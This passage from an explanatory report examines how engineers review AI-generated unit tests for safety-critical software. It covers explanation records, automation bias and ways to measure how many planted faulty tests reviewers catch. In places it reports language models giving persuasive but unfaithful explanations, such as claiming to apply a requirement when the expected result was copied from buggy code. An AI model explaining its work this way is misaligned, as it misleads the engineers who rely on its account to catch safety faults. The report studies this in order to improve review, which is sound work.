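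Planted defects can also waste computing time when they don't change how the program behaves. Foster and colleagues examined 381 altered versions by hand and found that 36 percent behaved exactly like the original. Many differed only in an added comment describing a nonexistent bug. Removing added comments, discarding identical copies and having a model judge the rest identified 96 percent of the versions that behaved like the original.

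The acceptance rates are a poor guide to whether the oracles are right. WhatsApp engineers accepted 50 of 91 tests and Messenger engineers accepted 90 of 100, but Foster and colleagues think the gap may simply reflect team culture. Engineers accepted tests mainly because they covered non-trivial code or an awkward special case. The prompt also presents the code to the model as the "original correct class", the same assumption that lets Test A through.

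*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's newest pipeline, which generates tests that are meant to fail on a proposed change and pass on the version before it. Meta (2026) presents this as a response to AI agents making code arrive faster. The most productive method has a model infer what the change is for, list the ways it could go wrong, plant those mistakes in the old version, and write tests to detect them. Of 811 tests written this way, 52 failed on the real change.

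Such a failure may only mean that the engineer intended the new behaviour. A set of rules and a panel of language models score each failure, and the models cut the number that people had to examine by about 70 percent. Engineers who receive a report see a question about the behaviour before any test code. For the boiler, they might read, "At 200 mm the burner used to stay on, and now it shuts off. Is that expected?" Most could answer that in seconds, and their answer lets somebody who knows the requirement check the test's oracle, meaning the result it expects.

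In September and October 2025, the team sent 41 such reports. Engineers confirmed 8 as real defects, 4 of which would have caused serious failures, and dismissed each of the others in a few minutes. The 811 tests come mostly from a later period, so the 41 reports are not a subset of those failures. One confirmed defect in five reports is a respectable yield, but the method only finds differences between versions. If the boiler code had shut the burner off at 200 since its first release, both versions would be wrong and no test would fail.

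### Embedded C at Hydac

Software for a boiler controller is more like the code at Hydac Software, a German company that develops embedded control software in C. *EmbC-Test* (Harnot, Komarnicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test generator that the company now uses. A general-purpose model doesn't know a company's function names or test conventions, so the tool retrieves relevant project files and adds them to the prompt.

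The tool splits C header files, source code and older tests into short passages and indexes them. For each requirement, it searches the index by meaning and by exact words, then combines the two rankings. It puts the five highest-ranked passages into the prompt with the project details and the requirement, and a cloud-hosted model writes the tests.

All the tests were valid code. With retrieved passages, 84.5 percent of them passed, compared with 62.4 percent with randomly chosen passages and 50.5 percent with none. The best line coverage was 67 percent, and the best branch coverage, which measures the paths taken at each decision, was 43 percent. Hydac's manual suites reached 93 and 76 percent, but they had been refined for months, while the tool had one attempt.

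Two experts judged the tests from the best configuration. They accepted 38.9 percent as written, wanted changes to 55.6 percent and would have rewritten 5.6 percent. Harnot and colleagues combine the first two groups into a "usability rate" of 94.4 percent, which is generous because most of those tests needed changes. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 18 ratings. If so, one different verdict would move a figure by more than five points.

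They estimate that the tool would cut the work on 57 requirements from 57 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66 percent. Generating the tests takes only about 13 minutes of the 19.2 hours, at 270 tests an hour. The total matches an assumption of one hour for each rewritten test, half an hour for each modified one, and no time for reading the tests that the experts accepted. Adding ten minutes to review each accepted test would reduce the saving to about 60 percent. That is still a lot of time, but it is estimated rather than measured.

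The experts gave the assertions an average of 4.61 out of 5 for correctness, which is encouraging. However, the recommended set-up gives the model context on how the algorithms work, including source code, and faulty source code leads models to copy bugs. A higher pass rate doesn't show whether this has happened, because retrieval may raise it either by supplying the right function names or by showing the model what the code does, which it can then write down as the expected result.

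Harnot and colleagues report no results for planted defects, so the size of this risk at Hydac is unknown. The company could measure it by planting defects and then generating tests twice, once with source code in the index and once with only the headers and older tests. If the pass rate were nearly the same without the source code, the company would have little reason to show it to the model.

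## Asking the tool to explain each test

Test A, which wrongly requires the boiler's burner to shut off at 200 millimetres, passed every automatic check, so an engineer has to review it. The engineer needs to know why the boiler should be tested at 200 millimetres, what a pass would show about the boiler, and what supports the expected result. A language model will answer all three questions, but its answers are useful only if the engineer can check them against something other than the test.

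### Checkable reasons and plausible stories

Suppose the model adds this comment to Test A: "200 mm is the critical safety threshold, so this test verifies that the burner shuts off." The comment reads well but gives the engineer nothing to look up. If the tool must instead quote the requirement and derive the result from it, it might write: "The burner must shut off when the water level is below 200 mm. The level is 200, which is below 200, so the burner shuts off." Both comments support the same wrong result, but the second lets an engineer see in seconds that the derivation is mistaken, because 200 is not below 200.

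A plausible comment may also misdescribe how the model produced the test. When someone asks a language model why its test requires the burner to shut off, the model generates new text, which may not match how it arrived at the expected result. A model that copied the result from the code might still produce the explanation that it applied the requirement, because that is the usual reason for a test. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its output.

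*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports unfaithful explanations in a closely related task, judging whether a program meets its requirements. The researchers gave language models correct and buggy programs to judge, using three styles of prompt. More elaborate prompts could make the models criticise correct code more often, or give "persuasive-but-unfaithful explanations" for wrong verdicts.

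Some tools are designed to write their explanations after making a decision. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that recommends accepting or rejecting a code change and gives its reasons. In a separate step, the tool asks the model to explain this feedback and highlight the relevant code. The paper describes the highlights as the fragments that most influenced the decision. But the model picks them after it has decided, so they are its own account of what influenced it rather than a measurement.

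Faithfulness matters less for a single test, because an engineer can check whether 200 is below 200 without knowing how the model reached its answer. It matters more when the team relies on the explanation for something the test cannot reveal, such as whether the expected result came from the code. The team can look for evidence of this without asking the model, because the program that sends the prompt can log every file it includes. If the boiler's source code is in the log, the model could have copied from it, whatever reason it gives. The log does not prove that the model did so, but the engineer can use it to decide which tests deserve more suspicion.

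### A template for the argument behind a test

*Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation* (Enoiu and Feldt, 2026) proposes a standard form for these reasons, called a test design argument. Traceability links already record which requirement a test addresses, and safety cases argue that a whole system is acceptably safe. A test design argument is meant to fill the gap between them by recording why a particular test exists and what supports it.

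Their template has four fields. The goal is the broader testing objective, the reason is why the test is needed in its context, the claim is what the test should demonstrate, and the evidence is what a reviewer can inspect. A closing sentence joins them: the test supports this claim, for this reason, based on this evidence, and so contributes to this goal.

The template's example is software that trips a nuclear reactor when a monitored signal leaves its safe range or a fault condition occurs. One test checks a low temperature, and a weaker one combines two faults.

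| | Low-temperature test | Two-fault test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Temperature −56, no error flags | Temperature −54, module and channel error flags both on |
| Expected result | Trip signal on | None given |
| Goal | Show that the software meets the requirement, and detect faults at its boundaries | Explore how faults interact near a boundary |
| Reason | The lower threshold is critical to safety and needs a boundary test | Experience on a related project suggests that trip logic may misbehave when several faults coincide near a boundary |
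| Claim | The controller activates the trip signal when the temperature is below the threshold | The test explores whether the trip signal behaves correctly with several faults near the boundary |
| Evidence | Requirement identifier, input and expected output, execution logs | Defect history from the related project, the lack of a specification for this combination, execution logs |

A reviewer of the low-temperature test can look up the requirement and compare it with the expected result, but the argument doesn't include the threshold. It appears from the inputs to be around −55, but the reviewer needs the actual number to tell whether −56 is a boundary test. Quoting the requirement would be better than giving only its identifier. The execution logs are less helpful than they appear because a reviewer can use them to confirm that the software tripped, but not that it should have.

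Without its argument, the two-fault test would look like an arbitrary combination of inputs, and somebody tidying the suite might delete it. The argument shows that an engineer had reason to worry about this combination and that the specification does not cover it clearly, so someone responsible for the requirements can decide whether the reactor should trip. If the team instead let a model fill in the expected result from the software's current behaviour, the gap would be hidden and the suite would enforce a rule that nobody had approved.

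Enoiu and Feldt also consider evidence stronger if someone else can inspect it, repeat it or trace it to a requirement. A link to a specific coverage item and the log of the run that reached it supports a test better than a general statement that the test "improves coverage". They count code, along with requirements and designs, among the work products that can serve as evidence. Code is reasonable evidence of which branch a test reaches, but not that the expected result is correct.

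An engineer or an AI assistant can fill in the template while designing a test, or a reviewer can use it later to look for missing reasons and evidence. No evidence supports either use yet. Enoiu and Feldt acknowledge that they have not evaluated the template on the output of AI assistants and still need to validate it with practitioners. They also acknowledge that an argument that follows the template may be wrong or useless.

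A model could easily fill in every field of the form for Test A, even though the test is wrong. The goal would be to detect boundary faults, the reason would be that 200 is the threshold, the claim would be that the burner shuts off at 200, and the evidence would be a requirement number and a log showing a pass.

### What testers think of generated explanations

Feldt also co-wrote *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026), a survey of how testers rate explanations written by a language model. The study looked at boundary pairs, which are pairs of similar inputs on either side of a change in a program's behaviour. In one pair, an email address with a single dot between two letters is valid, but the same address with two dots is not.

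The researchers chose five pairs for each of four small functions, which checked email addresses, formatted byte counts, created dates and calculated body mass index. GPT-4.1 explained each of the 20 pairs in at most 150 characters. Twenty-seven software professionals (14 practitioners and 13 researchers) rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. They had a median of ten years' experience, but only six worked with embedded systems. The survey did not reveal that a language model had written the explanations. Six participants later gave interviews.

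Overall, 63.5 percent of the ratings were positive (4 or 5), 19.5 percent neutral and 17 percent negative. Each of the four criteria averaged 3.7 or 3.8. Ten participants said they would consider using a test generator that gave such explanations, two said they would not, and the rest answered maybe.

One of the explanations was false. GPT-4.1 wrote that the year field had grown from three digits to four, but the date function had turned the year 199 into "0199" and the year 200 into "0200", which both have four digits. Participants could see both outputs beside the explanation, and some pointed out the error in their comments. The median rating was 2 for usefulness but 3, the neutral midpoint, for correctness.

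Akbarova and colleagues conclude that participants largely disagreed that this explanation was accurate or useful. The usefulness ratings fit that conclusion better than the correctness ratings, whose median of 3 means at least half of the raters did not mark the explanation as incorrect. Some may have chosen the midpoint because they were unsure, or tired from a survey that took 65 minutes on average. Even so, anyone could have confirmed this error by counting digits, whereas an error in a braking requirement would usually take more work to find.

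The ratings do not measure how well people detect errors. The researchers did not plant faulty tests for participants to find, and a single accidental mistake is not enough to estimate a detection rate. The researchers also suggest that some participants may have rated the tool highly for finding an interesting boundary rather than for explaining it. One interviewee worried that with explanations "you might focus only on what is explained to you".

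From the comments and interviews, the researchers derived seven requirements for tools that explain boundaries:

- Adjust the amount of detail to the reader's experience, with short summaries that can expand.
- Link terms and rules to standards, specifications or other authoritative references.
- Use a fixed order, starting with the valid side of the boundary and then the invalid side.
- Show at least one more example near the boundary.
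- State the assumptions and domain rules on which the boundary depends.
- Let the reader question the explanation in a conversation.
- Show the explanation inside the tools that engineers already use.

When the researchers removed the length limit and added some of these requirements to the prompt, GPT-4.1 explained a confusing byte-count error more fully, giving extra examples and stating an assumption. The researchers considered the new explanation an improvement but did not ask the participants to rate it.

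For safety work, the references, extra examples and stated assumptions are the most valuable because they give a reviewer something to check. For the boiler, showing the results at 199, 200 and 201 millimetres beside the word "below" would make Test A's mistake much easier to see. Conversations are harder to recommend because a model's persuasive replies could lead a reviewer to drop a valid objection, and nobody could examine the exchange later unless the team had saved it.

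### Do explanations help people find bugs?

Before language models were in common use, Panichella, Panichella and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance*, tested whether written summaries helped people work with generated tests. They used EvoSuite, which searches for a small set of Java tests with high coverage. It takes the expected results from the program's current behaviour, even when that behaviour is wrong.

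Their tool, TestDescriber, used fixed rules to add comments to these tests. The comments described the class (a unit of code), the share of its statements that each test ran, what each line of the test did, and which conditions in the program were true or false. The tool took its account of the conditions from a recorded run, so that account was faithful in a way that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning is not.

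Thirty people (seven professional developers, the rest students or researchers) each worked on two small Java classes with five planted bugs apiece. They had summaries for only one of the classes. The instructions warned them that the expected results might reflect bugs and needed checking.

With summaries, the median participant fixed three bugs instead of two in one class and four instead of two in the other, and both differences were statistically significant. Panichella and colleagues summarise this as finding twice as many bugs, which is true of only one class. Participants had up to 45 minutes per class, so the experiment does not show whether summaries save time. The researchers also counted bugs fixed in the program rather than faulty tests rejected. Participants most often named the source code as their best source of information.

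Later studies tried to make generated tests easier to read. In *DeepTC-Enhancer*, Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported that generated summaries and better names significantly improved readability in an evaluation with 36 developers. *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that renames tests and variables without changing what the tests do, and reports readability comparable to that of developer-written tests. Readable tests are easier to review, but a good name can also make a bad test more convincing. Test A, for example, would look more trustworthy if it were named "burner shuts off at low water" instead of "test0".

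UTGen, a tool from Delft University of Technology, combines EvoSuite with a language model that adds comments and supplies more realistic test data and clearer names. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhancing the Understandability of Generated Unit Tests* (Deljouyi, Koohestani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 32 participants fixed bugs in two classes. Participants fixed significantly more bugs with UTGen's tests, but the benefit was clear in only one class. The paper also reports that they took up to 20 percent less time. Because UTGen also changed the data and names, the result cannot be credited to the explanatory comments alone.

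In a more recent experiment, people judged the expected behaviour directly. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with its documentation and an assertion about its result. The programmers could assume that the function was correct, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct result.

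The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident about both, at around 4 out of 5.

The researchers also varied the comment that came with each assertion. Some comments described the assertion exactly, some were too strict, some left out a condition, and some had both faults. Other assertions had no comment. Overall, the comments did not improve accuracy. Poor comments lowered it compared with exact ones, with an odds ratio of 0.58. If accuracy were 65 percent with exact comments, that ratio would put it at about 52 percent with poor ones. Poor comments also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

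In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud as they judged assertions. They often compared each part of the assertion with the documentation, which helps to explain how developers can accept a wrong assertion. In the researchers' example, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given limit. A model's assertion about it seemed to cover everything in the documentation because it mentioned the numbers, the distance and the limit, but it ignored pairs of equal numbers. A list containing 2 twice should count as having two close numbers, and this assertion would reject that answer.

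These results differ from those of the earlier experiments, plausibly because the explanations contained different information. TestDescriber reported which conditions in the program a test had triggered, which is hard to see from the test itself. The comments that Kaufman and colleagues used restated the assertion in English. Even when such a restatement is exact, readers must compare it with the intended behaviour to discover that the assertion is wrong. The tasks also differed, since the people fixing bugs could run and edit the code. No experiment has compared the two kinds of comment on the same task.

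None of these experiments used safety-critical software. Kaufman and colleagues come closest to showing that explanations can make people accept wrong output, but their accuracy figure for poor comments combines correct and incorrect assertions. A safety reviewer would have a harder task than their participants, because the code might be wrong as well as the assertions.

Code review offers less direct evidence. Gao and colleagues asked 34 people to accept or reject real code changes with help from their AI reviewer. Participants trusted it most (3.99 out of 5) when it gave a recommendation, review comments and explanations beside the code. They agreed with it most often (89 percent of the time) when it gave the recommendation and comments without the explanations. Trust and agreement were both lowest when it gave a recommendation alone.

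The researchers suggest that fuller explanations may have led people to question the tool more. That would help if they questioned its mistakes, but agreement rates alone cannot show whether they did, because people should agree with correct recommendations. A company choosing between explanation styles would need to know how many wrong recommendations people rejected, and would learn little from trust scores or acceptance rates.

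### A minimum explanation record

A safety project could combine Enoiu and Feldt's template with these findings in a short record for each generated test. Most of the record can be facts that a program collects and checks, which leaves the engineer more time for the judgements that need a person. (A tool that ranks or skips tests would need a different record, because it makes no claim about the expected result.)

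| What the record contains | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement identifier, version and exact wording | The requirement exists and the quotation matches its current text | Whether the test addresses the right requirement and the wording is clear |
| Input and the reason for choosing it | The test uses this input | Whether the case matters and which related cases are missing |
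| Expected result, derived from the requirement | The test contains the same result, and it agrees with a formula if one exists | Whether the derivation is right |
| Coverage item, such as a branch or condition | The test reaches it when run | Whether the requirement accounts for the code that the test reached |
| Model, version and files in the prompt | The entries match the log | How much extra scrutiny the test needs if the model saw the code |
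| Assumptions and gaps | The field is not empty | Whether the assumptions are safe and who should resolve the gaps |

A program should fill in as many of these fields as possible, because a model can invent a requirement number or a coverage result as easily as a reason. The program can use the requirement's identifier to copy its wording from the requirements database. It can take the coverage item from an actual run and the list of files from the prompt log. The model then needs to supply only the reason for the input, the derivation of the expected result and any assumptions.

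The derivation should be short enough to check line by line. For Test A, it would have to conclude "burner off" from "below 200 mm" and a level of 200, which is invalid because 200 is not below 200. The record has no field for general comments on how useful or thorough the test is. If the tool writes one anyway, the team could hide it until the engineer has decided, since Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that a poor comment can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

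If reading the record added one minute to each review, reviewing 2,000 tests would take another 33 hours. A team could save some of this time by grouping tests that share a requirement, so that the engineer reads the requirement once and checks several derivations against it.

Nobody has tested this combination of fields, so a company should try it on its own reviewers before relying on it. The company could plant faulty tests, give some reviewers the record and others only the tests and requirements, and compare how many faults each group catches.

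The record also needs a rule for empty fields. In the reactor example, the two-fault test has no expected result because the specification does not clearly provide one. A tool that required every field would make the model more likely to invent a result. A safer tool would accept "not specified", keep the test out of the approved suite, and send the question to the person responsible for the requirement.

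## Reviewing generated tests and measuring what reviewers miss

A reviewer with an explanation record to check can still miss a fault and let a faulty test into the suite. The catch rate is the share of faulty tests that a reviewer detects. In the two experiments that come closest to measuring it for generated oracles, average catch rates ranged from 41 to 74 percent, and experienced participants did no better than the rest. Neither experiment used safety engineers or safety-critical software, so a company that relies on review has to measure its own rate.

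### Two experiments from before language models

Tools could propose oracles long before language models could. Daikon, for example, records data from a program as it runs and lists invariants, which are statements that held true every time. Some hold only by coincidence. If the boiler ran only at water levels above 250 millimetres during the recording, Daikon might propose that the level always exceeds 250. A team has to remove such statements before using the rest as oracles, and an earlier study had suggested that this was easy.

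In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) tested that claim with 30 students at two Korean universities. Each student received one of three small Java classes and spent 20 to 25 minutes writing invariants by hand to become familiar with it. The students then had 35 or 60 minutes to mark between 84 and 127 generated invariants as correct or incorrect, and could assume that the program was correct.

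Depending on the class and university, students misjudged an average of 9 to 32 percent of the correct invariants and 26 to 59 percent of the incorrect ones, so they caught 41 to 74 percent of the incorrect invariants. They had only 24 to 42 seconds for each invariant, so more time might have helped.

Individual students differed far more than these averages suggest. On one class, the best student in a group caught 86 percent of the incorrect invariants and the worst caught 7 percent. Neither grades nor professional experience explained the differences. Many invariants confused some students but not others, whereas Staats and colleagues had expected most to be either obvious or baffling to everyone. A team therefore can't solve the problem by banning one kind of oracle.

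*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with a more realistic task. The 97 participants, nearly all students, had an hour to test a small Java class containing five planted bugs. Some wrote their tests by hand, while others started from tests that EvoSuite had generated. EvoSuite copies its expected results from the code's current behaviour, so its users could expose a bug by noticing and correcting a wrong expected result.

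EvoSuite raised coverage by as much as 300 percent, but its users did not find significantly more bugs in any class. In the first experiment, they found an average of 0.38 bugs in a class called Option, which handles command-line options, compared with 0.89 for people working by hand. The generated tests already contained inputs that could have exposed an average of 3.0 bugs, about eight times as many as EvoSuite's users found, if somebody had corrected the expected results.

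Their finished suites for Option also contained an average of 8.5 tests that would fail on a correct version of the class, compared with 1.2 in the handwritten suites. Fraser and colleagues expected people to correct these tests during the hour, but the number stayed roughly constant. In the second experiment, however, people testing a class for fractions produced more faulty tests by hand (9.5, compared with 5.1), although that difference could be due to chance.

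The researchers misconfigured EvoSuite for one class, so it wrote many tests that expected an error message about a missing file. The error never occurred when participants ran the tests, so those tests failed. In one of the study's more worrying results, no participant pointed out the problem.

### People reviewing AI-written assertions and code

In a more recent experiment on oracles by Kaufman and colleagues, 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, caught 49 percent of the incorrect assertions that a language model had written. General experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions and use of language models did not predict how accurately participants judged the assertions.

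Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took an average of 123 seconds, while those who accepted it took 97. With correct assertions, participants took about the same time whether they judged them accurately (103 seconds) or not (108 seconds). At roughly two minutes each, checking 2,000 assertions would take 67 hours, and a whole test has more to check than its assertion.

The catch rate depended heavily on which assertion people saw. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates, so its expected result for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] was [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10 percent of participants caught this mistake. For a function about matching parentheses, 82 percent rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18 percent accepted the correct one. Participants may have found both versions confusing and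 rejected whichever they saw.

When faulty tests are rare, reviewers can discard many correct tests for each faulty one they remove. Suppose 160 of 2,000 generated tests are faulty and reviewers perform as these programmers did, accepting 74 percent of the correct tests and catching 49 percent of the faulty ones. They would reject about 480 correct tests and 78 faulty ones. The share of faulty tests in the suite would fall from 8 percent to just under 6, a small improvement for 67 hours of work. The real result could be worse, because half the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, and reviewers who expect few faults may look less carefully.

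A much larger experiment at Microsoft measured reviewers' opinions of code rather than whether they found its bugs. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 of the company's engineers each review four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether a label said the author had used AI and whether it described the author as junior or senior.

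In a study by Butler and colleagues, the AI label made no detectable difference to how engineers rated the code or its author, but engineers rated the same code lower when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Some engineers left no comment on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one comment partway through. They do not report how many of the bugs the engineers found.

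Labelling a test "AI-generated" may therefore do little to make reviewers stricter, at least where nearly everyone uses AI, as 98 percent of these engineers did. Butler and colleagues cite an older study in which engineers rejected patches (small code changes) more often when they were labelled as machine-written. The label is still worth keeping for traceability, but a team might hide the name and rank of whoever prompted the model until the review is finished.

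Giving reviewers an AI-written review to start from can also make them miss problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers, in which those who started from an AI review focused on the places it had flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the AI reviews led people to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save time.

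None of these experiments had safety engineers review tests of safety-critical software. A safety engineer would know the product better than these participants knew theirs, and could usually run the code and consult colleagues. But the engineer might have to review hundreds of tests instead of ten, and the code being tested could itself be wrong. It is hard to say which difference would matter more.

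### Automation bias and difficult judgements

Automation bias, or trusting a tool's suggestion too readily, can affect every later step of a review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that links a code change to the wrong issue. The code's author approves the link without checking it, and other agents then summarise the change incorrectly and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. Similarly, if a test generator cited the wrong requirement, an engineer who accepted the citation would miss the fault even when carefully comparing the test with that requirement.

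Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. One is automation bias, and the other is that it is harder to show that an assertion is wrong than to confirm that it is right. To reject an assertion, a reviewer has to think of a correct result that would fail it, and a reviewer who doesn't think of one will probably accept the assertion. Staats and colleagues found the same imbalance among students judging the output of a conventional tool.

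Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people identical assertions and saying that a colleague wrote some and a model wrote the others. Butler and colleagues did something similar for code, but measured ratings rather than bugs found. If difficulty is the main cause, warning engineers not to trust the tool will achieve little, and the team should make the judgement easier instead.

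Fatigue and time pressure probably make reviewers miss more problems, but there is little evidence from software review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its advice about time pressure on an experiment with pathologists and cautions that the setting was not software review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects of AI-written code that researchers still need to investigate.

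### Making faults easier to notice

Before revealing Test A's expected result, the review screen could show the engineer the boiler requirement and a water level of 200 millimetres, then ask whether the burner should be on or off. If the engineer answered "on", a program would flag the conflict with Test A's expected "off". The engineer can't approve the test by skimming it, because approval requires an answer.

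None of the experiments above tested this arrangement. In the experiment by Staats and colleagues, students wrote their own invariants before judging the generated ones and still made many mistakes, so becoming familiar with the program beforehand is not enough. The engineer probably has to commit to an answer for the particular test. This takes longer than approval, and it does not help if the engineer misreads the requirement and reaches the same wrong answer that the model generated.

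The same order makes sense for AI review comments. The 29 developers went straight to the places the AI had flagged. An engineer who reads the test before the comments has a chance to find what the AI missed.

Reviewers can easily tick a checklist box labelled "expected result is correct" without checking the result. It would be better to have them give a correct result that the test would wrongly reject, or a wrong result that it would accept. In the think-aloud sessions run by Kaufman and colleagues, participants decided 29 times that an assertion was wrong. In 18 of those cases, they worked through an example that broke it, usually to confirm a suspicion. A checklist could make reviewers look for such an example before they suspect a fault. When participants relied on intuition for any part of their judgement, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

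For a threshold such as the boiler's, the checklist item could ask the engineer to work out the expected results just below, at and just above the limit. The think-aloud sessions suggest why this might help, but Kaufman and colleagues did not test a checklist.

Smaller batches may help reviewers stay attentive. Kaufman and colleagues gave each participant only ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. This is a rough observation from a small trial rather than a recommended limit, but ten is far fewer than several hundred tests in an afternoon. Ten assertions take about 20 minutes at the speed they measured. A team with 2,000 tests would need 200 such batches, spread over more days or more people.

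Requiring a minimum time per test is less promising. People who caught incorrect assertions took longer, but perhaps only because they had noticed something and stopped to investigate. An engineer who has to wait two minutes before approving a test can spend that time on something else.

**Planted errors.** A team can mix deliberately faulty tests into the review queue. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. Reviewers who know that the queue contains faulty tests have a reason to keep looking. The team can also check whether any of the other measures works by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch with and without it.

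### Measuring a team's own catch rate

An acceptance rate, such as the 73 percent among Meta's engineers, does not measure how many of the accepted tests were faulty. To measure that, the team needs a set of tests that it already knows to be correct or faulty.

1. Somebody who will not review the tests collects real faulty tests that the generator has produced and writes similar ones. A second person confirms that each contradicts its requirement.
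2. The team gives the planted tests the same format, comments and explanation records as the others and scatters them through the normal queue. Reviewers know that there are planted tests but not how many or where.
3. Reviewers work at their usual speed, with their usual tools.
4. The team counts a fault as caught only if the reviewer rejected or corrected the test for the right reason. It also counts how many correct tests reviewers rejected.
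5. The team removes every planted test by checking the suite against its list, then repeats the trial when the model, the workload or the reviewers change.

The planted tests have to pass the automatic checks, because otherwise reviewers would never see them. A test that expects the burner to shut off at 200 would fail on correct code, so the team has to plant the matching mistake in a separate copy of the code and show reviewers that copy with its results. The team must discard the copy afterwards, because shipping the planted defect could injure someone.

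Suppose the team plants 50 faulty tests and reviewers find 40. The catch rate is 80 percent, but another 50 tests would probably have given a slightly different figure. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, so the interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent. If 160 of the 2,000 generated tests are faulty, about 32 will pass review, with a range of about 18 to 53. If reviewers found 160 of 200 planted tests, the interval would narrow to about 74 to 85 percent.

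Even at the best end of the range, 18 faulty tests remain in the suite, so it is debatable whether 80 percent justifies the "high" confidence needed for a TD1 rating.

### What the calculation assumes

Above all, the calculation assumes that the planted faults resemble the real ones. If the planted faults are easier to spot, it overstates how many real faults reviewers catch. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, a team would have measured a catch rate of 10 percent by planting only mistakes like the duplicate elements, and 82 percent by planting only mistakes like the parentheses.

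The team can reduce this problem by reporting the catch rate for each kind of fault. Suppose 30 of the 50 planted tests have a wrong threshold and reviewers catch 28 of them, while the other 20 omit a condition and reviewers catch 12. The total is still 40 out of 50. But if 70 percent of the generator's real faults are missing conditions and the rest are wrong thresholds, reviewers will catch 70 percent of its faulty tests, and 48 will pass review instead of 32. The team still has to learn the real mixture from faulty tests found in some other way, and that record will not include faults nobody has noticed.

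The calculation also treats the 50 tests as independent. If the team plants five faults in each of ten requirements, a reviewer who misreads one requirement may miss all five. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of faults in each group and *ρ* measures how similar outcomes are within a group. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.3, the 50 faults carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. The interval widens to between 60 and 91 percent, and the number of faulty tests that pass could be from about 14 to 64. Planting one fault per requirement avoids the problem.

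Correcting for several defects belonging to the same case can overturn a result. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four ways of running an AI reviewer on eight cases with planted defects, and the apparent improvement disappeared after this correction. Kwon points out that even a method that won on five cases and lost on none would not have reached the usual standard of significance on the sign test, which counts only wins and losses, because it would have needed six wins.

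A team that wants to know whether reviewers tire would need to combine results from several trials. If reviewers caught 23 of 25 planted faults (92 percent) in the first half of their sessions and 17 of 25 (68 percent) in the second, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time even if reviewers did not tire.

Reviewers also have to treat the trial as ordinary work. If they are unusually careful because they know about it, the measured detection rate will be too high. Planting a few faults every week is less likely to cause this than holding one large exercise. Managers should avoid using the scores in appraisals, since reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

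The range of 18 to 53 assumes that the team knows there are 160 faulty tests, but in practice the team knows only how many real faults reviewers found. If they found 128 and the catch rate is 80 percent, there were probably 128 ÷ 0.8 = 160 in total. A lower catch rate would mean both a larger total and a larger share missed. At 67 percent, there would be about 191 faulty tests, and reviewers would have missed 63 of them. At 89 percent, there would be about 144, and they would have missed 16.

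### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer who also catches 80 percent would miss about 6 of the 32 tests that the first reviewer let through, assuming that the two reviewers' misses are independent. If they always miss the same faults, all 32 remain.

Two average reviewers will probably make some, but not all, of the same mistakes. The students in the experiment by Staats and colleagues disagreed about many invariants, so a second opinion would have caught some mistakes. But some invariants were harder for nearly everyone, and the students who judged the hard ones correctly were usually the better judges overall.

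The team can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by giving both the same 50 planted tests, without letting either see the other's decisions. If each finds 40 and their misses are unrelated, they should miss about 2 of the same tests. If they miss 6 in common, together they catch 88 percent.

| Review | Planted faults missed | Faulty tests that pass, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 of 50 | About 32 |
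| Two reviewers with unrelated misses | 2 of 50 | About 6 |
| Two reviewers who share some misses | 6 of 50 | About 19 |
| Two reviewers with identical misses | 10 of 50 | About 32 |

Two engineers are more likely to miss different things if they review in different ways. One could read each test against its requirement while the other works out the expected results without seeing the test. Telling the second reviewer that the first has approved a test would be a mistake, because it gives them another suggestion to agree with.

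### Using AI as the second reviewer

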